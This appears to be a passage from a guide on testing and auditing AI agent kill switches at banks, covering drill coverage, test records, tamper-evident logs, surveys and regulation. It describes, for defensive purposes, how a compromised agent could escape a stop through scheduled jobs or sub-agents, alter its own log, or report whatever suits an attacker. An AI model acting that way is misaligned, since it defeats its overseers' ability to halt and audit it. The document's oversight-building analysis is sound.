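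A new model is the hardest case. The gateways will refuse a revoked credential whichever model the agent uses. But Khan found that models differ in how often they request two actions at once, so a new one may get past an approval step more often. It may also start more sub-agents or schedule more jobs. It therefore seems reasonable to keep the gateway results and repeat the other tests.

A pass can also lapse when the agent stays the same. Suppose the bank raises an agent's payment limit and, because the possible loss is now higher, cuts its revocation time objective from 5 minutes to 2. A drill that took 4 minutes passed under the old objective but fails under the new one. A pass can also lapse if the only engineer who knew how to disable the ledger key leaves.

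Developers sometimes forget to report a change or think it too small to mention. Instead of relying on their reports, the bank can save a list of the agent's tools, credentials, gateways, sub-agents and model version at each drill. A program then compares that list with the current settings every night and cancels the pass if something material differs.

This works less well for agents the bank has bought, because the vendor may replace the model without telling anyone. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised a related question with American Banker about whether a collections agency that sends AI-generated messages to a bank's customers must tell the bank when it changes them. A contract can require notice of new models and tools. Without that requirement, the bank could set a shorter age limit for tests of that vendor's agents.

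### How quickly coverage erodes

Suppose material changes reach each agent at random, once every m days on average. The bank tests every agent every T days, and every agent passes. The chance that an agent is still unchanged t days after its test is e^(−t/m). Averaging this over the time between tests gives the share of agents with a valid test:

average share = (m / T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

If changes come every 45 days on average and tests every 90, the average share of agents that have not changed since their last test is (1 − e^(−2)) / 2, or about 43 percent. The bank passes every drill it runs, but on an average day more than half of its agents have changed since they were last tested.

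| Time between tests | Tests per agent per year | Average share with a valid test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 12% |
| 90 days | 4 | 43% |
| 30 days | 12 | 73% |
| 7 days | 52 | 93% |

The 45-day figure is invented, so a bank should use its own change records instead. For an agent that changes once every two years, a yearly test would be valid about 79 percent of the time.

Coverage also depends on the date of the count. If the invented bank tests all its agents in the first week of each quarter, coverage is close to 100 percent at the end of that week and about 14 percent just before the next round. An average over the quarter is fairer than either figure, and the lowest value is worth reporting beside it.

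Real changes often come in bursts, and the formula then underestimates coverage. If a developer releases five changes to an agent on one day, only the first cancels its pass. A change to a shared system, such as a gateway upgrade, can cancel 120 passes at once. The bank can avoid 120 new drills by recording results for each component separately. It then retests the gateway with a dummy agent, and each agent keeps its existing results for its own ledger key, sub-agents and scheduled jobs.

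Testing after each change makes better use of the testers' time than testing on a fixed calendar. If the bank retests an agent five days after each change, the agent has a valid pass for an average of 45 days and then none for five, so it has a valid pass 90 percent of the time. This takes about seven tests a year, whereas monthly testing takes 12 and achieves only 73 percent. Many of the monthly tests are on agents that haven't changed, while an agent that changes the day after its test waits four weeks for the next one. Adding the 90-day age limit to testing after each change brings the total to about eight tests a year.

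Wolters Kluwer similarly recommends retesting fraud-detection models when their detection rates drop, rather than on a yearly schedule, because criminals continuously adapt to them.

The obvious objection is the extra work. At seven tests a year each, the bank's 120 agents need almost 900 tests a year, or three to four every working day, compared with fewer than 500 a year under quarterly testing. Most of the tests could be the small retests in the table of changes, and a program can run many of them. Developers may also put off useful changes to avoid a test, or combine several changes into one release, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failed test.

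The five-day gap disappears if the retest is the last step of the release, so that the agent gets no production work until it passes. An urgent security fix is an exception, because delaying it would usually be riskier than running the agent for a day without a valid pass.

### Coverage by risk and by access path

An overall figure gives equal weight to an agent that reads exchange rates and one that sends payments. The invented bank's 60 valid passes look different when it sorts its registered agents by what they can do.

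| What the agent can do | Registered agents | With a valid pass | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move money | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Change records | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Only read data | 60 | 35 | 58% |

The bank has tested its read-only agents most thoroughly, although they pose the least risk. Setting a separate target for each group would correct this. The bank could, for example, require a valid pass for all 20 agents that can move money before it does any more testing on the read-only ones.

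The bank has not yet assigned the 30 unregistered agents to a group. Coverage of the riskiest group is 25 percent if none of them can move money, and 10 percent (5 out of 50) if all of them can. Until the bank checks what the 30 can do, it knows only that coverage lies in that range, so it should sort them before testing them.

Counting access paths shows where work remains. Suppose each of the 20 money-moving agents has four paths, and 65 of the 80 paths (81 percent) have a valid pass. If the other 15 paths belong to 15 different agents, only 5 agents (25 percent) have a valid pass on every path. The 25 percent figure summarizes the risk better because an attacker needs only one path that stays open.

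The 81 percent is still useful for planning. If 12 of the 15 missing paths lead to the older ledger system, testing those 12 keys would raise the number of agents with a full pass from 5 to 17. But the bank should also drill some agents as a whole. An operator who can close any one path in two minutes may need eight minutes to close all four, and only a drill of the whole agent would show this.

### Ways to inflate the figure

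Testers can distort the coverage figure without being dishonest. If a drill takes one hour for a read-only agent and eight hours for a payment agent, a team with 40 hours can test either 40 read-only agents or 5 payment agents. If management asks only for a higher percentage, the team will sensibly test the read-only agents.

Rerunning failed drills can seriously inflate reported coverage. If a kill switch meets its objective only half the time, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. A bank that records only the final result would therefore report high coverage for switches that fail half the time. The first attempt should decide the result. A rerun should count only after someone has found and fixed the cause, and the report should still show the original failure.

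A team can also inflate the percentage by stretching the definitions. It can describe a new tool as a minor change, call an agent a pilot to remove it from the denominator, or split one harmless agent into ten that are quick to test. The bank can make this harder by having someone outside the team set the rules and approve every removal from the register. It also helps to list the agents that have gone longest without a pass, by name and owner, so that a payment agent nobody has tested for 200 days is visible even when the percentage is high.

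### What the surveys asked

Most published figures on kill switches support less than their headlines claim. In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals at institutions ranging from community banks to those with more than $50 billion in assets. It asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" and offered four answers. Model kill-switch protocols were chosen by 34 percent of respondents, and regulatory reporting of AI failures by 38 percent.

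Respondents had to pick their weakest area, so the question only measures how a bank's four areas compare with each other. A bank with a well-tested kill switch could be in the 34 percent if its other three areas are stronger, and a bank with no kill switch could be in the other 66 percent if its regulatory reporting is even worse. The result therefore doesn't show how many banks have kill switches. The question also covers models in general, which may not be agents, and doesn't mention testing.

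Both later accounts omit this distinction. In a press release about its own survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026) wrote that 34 percent had said the protocols "aren't in place". American Banker added the two most common answers together and reported in its headline that 72 percent of banks lack kill switches or failure reporting, when 72 percent was the share of respondents who felt least prepared in those areas.

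Only the Kiteworks survey has a figure on testing. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, surveyed 459 security, compliance and IT professionals in the second quarter of 2026, 16 percent of them in financial services. Among organisations with AI in production, 23 percent had never tested whether they could terminate an AI agent. The report doesn't give the wording of the survey question.

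The other 77 percent do not necessarily have working kill switches, because an organisation leaves the "never" group by testing one agent once, whatever the result. The figures are also hard to reconcile. About 294 of the 459 organisations had AI in production, and 77 percent of those is about 226. But the report puts the share of all organisations with a kill switch at 30 percent (about 138) in some places and 21 percent (about 96) in others. Many of the 226 must have tested something less formal, or given an answer such as "don't know" that the report doesn't show. The report's disclaimer says that AI helped to analyse the data and write the text, and that this can introduce errors.

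In an earlier survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders, Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) found that 60 percent couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. It projected that 26 to 36 percent would still lack a kill switch at the end of 2026. The later survey put the share at 70 or 79 percent, which Kiteworks describes as a widening gap. But the two surveys had different respondents, so the change may reflect who answered more than what firms did.

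WRITER, which sells an AI agent platform, measured executives' confidence in stopping a rogue agent. Its survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and included 1,200 top executives in several countries. WRITER's press release, *60% of Companies Plan to Lay Off Employees Who Won’t Adopt AI*, reports that 35 percent weren't very confident that they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent causing financial or reputational damage. WRITER's blog post *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) instead reports that 35 percent "couldn't immediately" do so. The survey's download page, WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), reports that 23 percent "can't stop a rogue agent". That figure may come from a different answer option, but the page doesn't explain it.

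Executives' confidence is a poor substitute for test results, since an executive may be sure a kill switch works without ever having seen a drill, or doubt it because a drill failed last week. In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), 18 percent of bank executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls, but such an audit covers far more than kill switches.

None of these surveys reports how many firms have tested recently or what share of their agents they tested. To find out, researchers would need three numbers from each firm: how many production agents it has, how many passed a live drill in the past 90 days, and how many of those have changed since the drill. They should also ask whether the firm has scanned for unregistered agents.

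## Evidence for auditors and supervisors in a financial firm

Auditors and supervisors who rely on a bank's coverage figure did not attend the drills, so they have to judge the kill switch from records. Rules for trading algorithms describe much of what those records should contain. Most of those rules don't apply to an agent that repairs payments, but a bank can use them as a guide.

### A sound design and a working control

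Auditors assess separately whether a control is well designed and whether it operated effectively. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when people and systems follow it as written. It operated effectively if they followed it and it worked throughout a stated period. When outside auditors examine service companies, their Type 1 reports cover a control's design on a single date, and their Type 2 reports also cover its operation over a period, often six to twelve months.

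An auditor judging the design of the hypothetical payment agent's kill switch needs documents that show the agent's access paths, the method for closing each one, the longest delay the bank expects, who may order a stop, and the clerks' fallback process. The auditor can find some gaps from these documents alone.

It is harder to show that the switch operated over a period. An approval step that handles ten payments a working day produces about 2,500 decisions a year, which an auditor can sample. But a kill switch may go a year without a real incident, so nearly all the evidence has to come from drills.

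The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), expects both kinds of evidence for trading algorithms. In a supervisory statement, the PRA (2018) asks firms to test the design and implementation of their risk controls before deployment and then periodically assess whether their kill switches "operate as intended".

A single successful drill in November shows that the switch worked then. To conclude that it had worked since January, the auditor needs drills spread over the year, results from automated tests with a dummy agent, and records of what changed between tests. The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading requires firms to record what each material change to the trading software was, who made it, who approved it and when it was made. Records of changes to a payment agent need the same four facts.

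Such records also let an auditor determine when a fault began. Suppose a drill on 9 June finds that the scheduler copies listed payments into a batch file before the operator can remove them. The change records show that a developer introduced this fault on 3 March, and the bank repairs it on 11 June. The control was defective for 100 days, although the bank knew about it for only two. The auditor should ask whether anyone used the switch in those 100 days and assumed it had worked.

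The auditor also has to choose which drills to examine, because agent owners could hand over only their best records. Even a fair sample from the register would miss every unregistered agent, so the auditor needs to check that the register is complete before relying on it.

### What a test record should contain

| Field | What the bank records | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | The agent's identity, model, tools and settings on the day | Whether the result still applies to the agent now running |
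| Access paths | Every known path, marked as tested or untested | Whether the drill included sub-agents, scheduled jobs and older systems |
| Order to stop | Who gave it, when and on what authority | Whether that person was allowed to stop the agent |
| Time of each stage | The decision, the issuer's entry, each gateway's refusal and the last effect | The time to revoke and the cause of any delay |
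| Effects | What the receiving systems recorded, and how the testers searched | Whether the agent's effects had ended |
| Exceptions | What failed, what nobody checked and what differed from production | How far to rely on the result |
| Repair | The cause, the change, who made it and who approved it | Whether the bank fixed the cause |
| Retest | The date and result of a new test of the repaired part | Whether the repair worked |

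The record should also include the pass criteria, with proof that the bank set them before the drill.

"No payments found" is weak evidence unless the record shows which search the testers ran, what period it covered and that it could have found a payment. If the same search finds the marked transactions that arrived before the stop and nothing later, it can detect payments, and the auditor can trust the empty result.

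Revocation times need stated start and end points. The PRA expects firms to assess the speed of their kill switches but doesn't define when the measurement ends. Elsewhere in the same statement, it measures latency from the sending of an instruction until the receiving system starts to act on it. A bank that timed its kill switch this way would stop timing when a gateway began to process the instruction to stop, and would miss any payment that left afterwards.

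A blank exceptions field should make an auditor suspicious, because a drill on an agent with several access paths and an outside provider will nearly always leave something unchecked. The field is easy to leave blank because every entry makes the result look weaker. The PRA expects test documentation to include material differences between the test environment and production.

The PRA also wants firms to track and document outstanding issues "to an auditable standard". For a failed drill, this should mean someone outside the team can follow the fault from discovery to retest without asking the agent's owner.

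The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggests recording more about the agent itself. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, mentions the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and its own interpretation of success. These records can help investigators understand why the agent made a payment, but they cannot show that the agent stopped, because a compromised agent may report whatever suits the attacker.

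### Keeping the agent and its owner from changing the record

If a compromised agent can write to its own log, it can delete the records of its last payments and make the stop look clean. A healthy agent can also destroy evidence if its task includes deleting old files. The systems that receive the agent's calls should therefore write the log entries, using an account the agent cannot access. The storage should accept new entries but not allow changes to existing ones, and the people who run the agent should not administer it.

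A chain of digital fingerprints makes later changes visible. For each new entry, the logging system calculates a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. If someone alters the entry for 10:04, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

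Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate all the fingerprints to hide the change. The bank can detect this by sending the latest fingerprint every hour to a system that only internal audit controls, because an altered log would no longer match audit's copy. Entries made since the last copy could still be altered undetected, so the bank should also send a fingerprint as soon as a drill ends.

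The chain shows only that an entry has not changed, and the entry may have been wrong from the start. Comparing the log with another firm's records can reveal such errors. The European Commission's regulation requires trading firms to reconcile their logs with records from trading venues, brokers and other partners. A bank could similarly compare its payment log with the statement from the clearing system that settles payments between banks. A payment that appears only on the statement would point to a false log or an unknown access path.

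This check would not have been possible in the invented drill, because the one-cent payments moved between two of the bank's own accounts and never reached a clearing system. Sending one marked payment to an account at another bank would make it possible.

The agent's owner should not decide whether the drill passed. The owner wants the agent to keep working and may have promised savings that depend on it. Even a scrupulous owner will tend to check the access paths the team already knows about. The PRA expects trading algorithms to be tested by a competent team that did not develop the code. The FSB's draft likewise assigns monitoring of an AI system after deployment to staff who did not design it.

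Under the European Commission's regulation, the risk management function writes a validation report each year with help from technical staff and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix the deficiencies.

For the payment agent, the operations team could carry out the stop while risk management sets the pass criteria, searches the payment system's records and decides whether the drill passed. Internal audit should not take part in the drill, because it would later be auditing its own work.

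Independent checkers know less about the agent than its engineers do and may overlook a path that the engineers would have thought of. The engineers can therefore list the paths and explain the system, while the checkers decide the result. A small bank may have no separate team to spare, and the FSB's draft allows smaller institutions to adapt its practices. In that case, the owners of two agents could check each other's drills. They might be lenient with each other, but this would still be better than each checking their own.

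### A weak and a strong record of the same drill

The full drill on the hypothetical payment agent failed because one marked payment went out with the nightly job. If the drill took place on 9 June, the bank could have recorded it in either of these ways.

| Field | Weak record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | "Payment agent" | Release 4.2, with the model version, tools and settings saved at 09:50 |
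| Access paths | Not stated | Payment gateway, records gateway, sub-agent, older ledger and nightly job, all tested |
| Order to stop | "Operations" | Shift manager, 10:00:00, under the bank's stop procedure |
| Time of each stage | Dashboard showed "revoked" at 10:00:20 | Issuer's entry at 10:00:20; refusal times for each gateway; last effect at 02:00:10 the next day |
| Effects | None in the agent's log | Last marked action on each path, taken from the receiving systems by risk management |
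| Exceptions | None | One of three listed payments had already moved to a batch file; no test during an outage |
| Repair | None | Stop procedure changed on 11 June to clear batch files as well; head of payments approved it |
| Retest | None | 16 June: three new listed payments, none sent by 03:00 the next day |
| Result | Pass, signed by the agent's owner | Fail on 9 June; nightly job passed on 16 June; signed by risk management |

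Everything in the weak record could be accurate except the result. The dashboard did show "revoked". A payment still went out afterwards, but the scheduler sent it, so it did not appear in the agent's log. An auditor could conclude from this record only that somebody used the switch.

The strong record describes a failed drill, but it gives the auditor more to rely on. It shows that four of the five paths closed within the 5-minute objective and that the repair worked for the nightly job. Because the retest covered only that one path, the next full drill must still show that the bank can close all five in one stop.

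A bank that ties managers' bonuses to the number of kill-switch tests passed will tend to get weak records. A supervisor could cause the same problem by treating every recorded failure as misconduct. It would be more sensible for supervisors to act against firms that don't record failures or leave them unrepaired.

### What existing rules require

A rule can require a firm to have a stop function, to test it, or to complete a stop within a certain time. Five sets of rules come closest to covering kill switches in financial firms. None of them sets a maximum number of seconds or minutes for a stop.

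The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is the most explicit that firms must have a kill function. It requires firms to be able to cancel orders immediately and to test this function every year. They must also test their continuity arrangements every year, including their policy for using the kill function. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets supervisor, has a separate entry for the kill function in a self-assessment template.

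The regulation sets one time limit in seconds, which requires a firm's monitoring systems to produce an alert within five seconds of the event. This limits part of the detection time but not the time to revoke.

The PRA's statement sets out a supervisor's expectations and is not a law. It describes kill switches as manual and automated controls that stop trading or block users' access and require a person to restart trading. The firm should assign an owner to these controls and write down who may restart trading and how it tests the switch. It should also keep one complete inventory of algorithms and another of risk controls. Staff independent of the developers should review both inventories at least once a year, and the PRA can ask to see them.

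Its inventory of risk controls would suit AI agents well. For each control, the firm records where it sits in the system, which other controls it depends on, its current setting and who may change that setting. An auditor could use the inventory to see whether several agents' kill switches depend on the same service to send revocations.

According to the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5* guide, US brokers and dealers with direct access to trading venues need controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be erroneous. The guide mentions neither a kill switch nor a time limit for stopping. Under the stricter requirements for the yearly review, set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the firm must follow written procedures and document the review, and its chief executive must certify each year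 that the controls comply with the rule.

A chief executive who personally certifies the controls has a good reason to ask for test records, but certification does not make the controls work. Knight Capital's losses in 2012, for example, occurred while the rule was in force.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must design network connections that they can cut instantly to keep an incident from spreading. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must also test the systems that support their critical or important functions. The testers may be employees or outsiders but must be independent.

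DORA does not specifically require a kill switch for AI agents. If an agent supports a critical function such as payments, however, a bank would find it hard to justify leaving the means of stopping it out of the testing that DORA does require.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the act classifies as high-risk to build them so that human overseers can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article sets no schedule for drills and no time limit for halting a system. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

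The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. They do not include repairing failed payments, and the entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

| Rule | What it covers | Must the firm have a stop? | Must it test the stop? | Time limit for the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's trading regulation | Algorithmic trading | Yes, for unexecuted orders | Yes, every year | "Immediately", with no figure |
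| PRA's statement | Algorithmic trading | Yes, as an expectation | Yes, periodically, including its speed | None |
| SEC's market access rule | Brokers' and dealers' access to trading venues | Not by name, but it must block certain orders | Yearly review of the controls | None |
| DORA | IT in most EU financial firms | It must be able to cut network connections | Yearly tests of systems behind critical functions | "Instantly", with no figure |
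| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Yes, built in by the provider | No schedule for drills | None |

If the invented bank is in the EU, DORA is the only one of these five that covers its payment agent. An agent that assesses individual loan applicants would also come under the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027. An agent that places trades would have to meet the trading rules, regardless of which software chooses the orders.

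The bank could voluntarily apply the trading standard to its payment agent. The parts on inventories, change records and independent testing would transfer well, but the yearly test would not be enough for an agent that changes every few weeks.

### Supervisors' positions on agents

The FSB and the Bank of England both addressed AI agents directly in 2026, but neither the FSB's practices nor the Bank's speech requires banks to test a kill switch.

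The FSB's June draft lists kill switches among the common forms of human oversight. It describes them as ranging from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover of work to people. The draft also suggests giving each agent its own identifier, which a bank needs in order to revoke one agent and leave the others running.

For agents that execute financial transactions, the draft suggests human approval or double authorisation above a certain value, audit trails, and limits on agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person makes the payment. Limiting access would change the invented agent most, because that agent releases payments itself. If a clerk had to release every payment, a compromised agent could do much less damage, but the bank would lose most of the speed it wanted from the agent. A reasonable compromise would be to require a clerk only for larger payments or changed account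 numbers.

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, strengthened its recommendations on agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB now recommends more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping the comparison seems right for kill switches too, since an agent that loses access may leave a scheduled program behind, which an employee usually doesn't.

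PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". A new tool already cancels the invented bank's test results. By the same reasoning, a major change to an agent's instructions should also cancel results that depend on its behaviour, such as those from a search for leftover work.

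Financial firms have lobbied against turning such suggestions into detailed rules. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep its approach principles-based and proportionate to the risk. This argument is strong for the time to revoke, because no single limit would suit every agent. It is weaker for test records, because a supervisor cannot compare banks' figures if each bank decides for itself what "tested" means. A rule could specify the fields of the record and let each bank set its own revocation time objective.

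In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. The Bank rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published in April and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the Bank and the FCA agreed that month to take steps in response to the criticism. The FCA's 2025 review of trading algorithms gives no direct guidance on payment agents.

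Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She acknowledged that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. If she is right, banks will depend more on being able to stop an agent that has started to go wrong, and will need better evidence that they can.

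Breeden also raised, as a question for research, a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which agent designs lead to herding, where many agents react to the same trigger in the same way.

A market-wide switch would address a problem that no single firm can solve. Each firm's agent might stay within its own limits while all of them sell at once, so no firm would have a reason to stop its agent. The switch would also halt agents that are working properly, so a mistaken stop would do far more harm than one at a single bank. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so there may still be time to study this. A market-wide switch for trading would not stop a bank's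 payment agent.

### When a vendor runs the agent

Many banks will buy agents that run on a vendor's computers. Who can stop such an agent depends on which systems its actions pass through.

| Arrangement | What the bank can stop itself | What only the vendor can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The bank runs the vendor's software | The agent's process, credentials and calls | Little, apart from any service the vendor still supplies |
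| The vendor hosts the agent, which calls the bank's gateways | Every call to the bank's systems | The agent's process, its sub-agents and any jobs the vendor holds |
| The vendor's agent acts through the vendor's own systems, for example to message customers | The supply of data and new cases | Everything the agent does with the cases it already has |

The SEC's market access rule requires a broker or dealer to have direct and exclusive control of its risk controls, with a limited exception for customers that are themselves registered brokers or dealers. The rule doesn't cover payments, but the principle suits them. If an agent can move a bank's money, the bank should be able to stop the payments without asking the vendor.

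When the vendor hosts the agent, the bank can test its own side as usual, by blocking the agent's identity at its gateways and checking the payment system for effects after the block. It can also ask the vendor for a separate test account, run a dummy agent there and order a stop during the night. This would show how long the vendor takes to answer the phone and how long its software takes to act.

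The bank usually can't see the vendor's queues or the sub-agents that the vendor's agent has started, so the contract has to give it the right to demand evidence about them from the vendor. For services that support critical or important functions, DORA requires the contract to give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. If using those rights would harm other customers, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. The bank remains responsible for meeting its legal duties either way.

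The FSB's draft advises banks to examine, before they buy, how far the provider has designed its system for human oversight and how far the provider itself oversees updates. For a kill switch, the contract should also cover:

- who at the bank may order a stop, and a contact who answers at any hour;
- the longest time to revoke, with the start and end points stated;
- a list of the agent's outstanding jobs on request, and the right to have the vendor cancel them;
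- joint drills, and the vendor's records of its own drills;
- copies of logs that neither the agent nor the vendor's support staff can alter.

A promise in a contract cannot replace a test. Suppose the vendor of the invented payment agent promises to stop it within 15 minutes. The agent could send 120,000 euros in that time, which exceeds the bank's tolerance of 100,000 euros even before adding the time needed to detect the problem and decide to stop the agent. If the vendor missed the deadline, the bank might recover damages later, but the payments would already have gone out. In the bank's own drill, the payment gateway shut the agent out in 45 seconds, so the bank should rely on its gateway and use the vendor's stop as a backup.

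A Type 2 report from the vendor's auditor can replace some of the bank's own testing. It is reasonable evidence about vendor mechanisms that the bank cannot reach, provided the auditor tested the kill switch itself and the report covers the product the bank uses. The bank should check which dates the report covers and whether it leaves out subcontractors, such as the company that supplies the language model. If the report's period ended in June, a letter from the vendor saying that nothing has changed since is only the vendor's own statement.

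A vendor's report cannot show whether the bank's own gateways block the agent, whether the bank's staff know whom to call, or whether its clerks can take over, so the bank has to test all of these itself. Similarly, the European Commission allows firms to test trading algorithms in a vendor's test environment but holds them fully responsible for the testing.

A vendor may also hesitate to stop an agent if the same switch would cut off its other customers. Before signing, the bank should ask whether the vendor can stop one customer's agent without cutting off the others, and should see it done in a joint drill.

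Someone outside the bank may also shut down a model that the bank still needs. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would apply to companies that offer the most expensive AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It therefore covers frontier developers, not the banks that use their models. After a serious incident, the government could order such a developer to shut its system down, and the developer would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable". A bank whose payment agent depended on that system might get no warning before it had to hand the work to its clerks.
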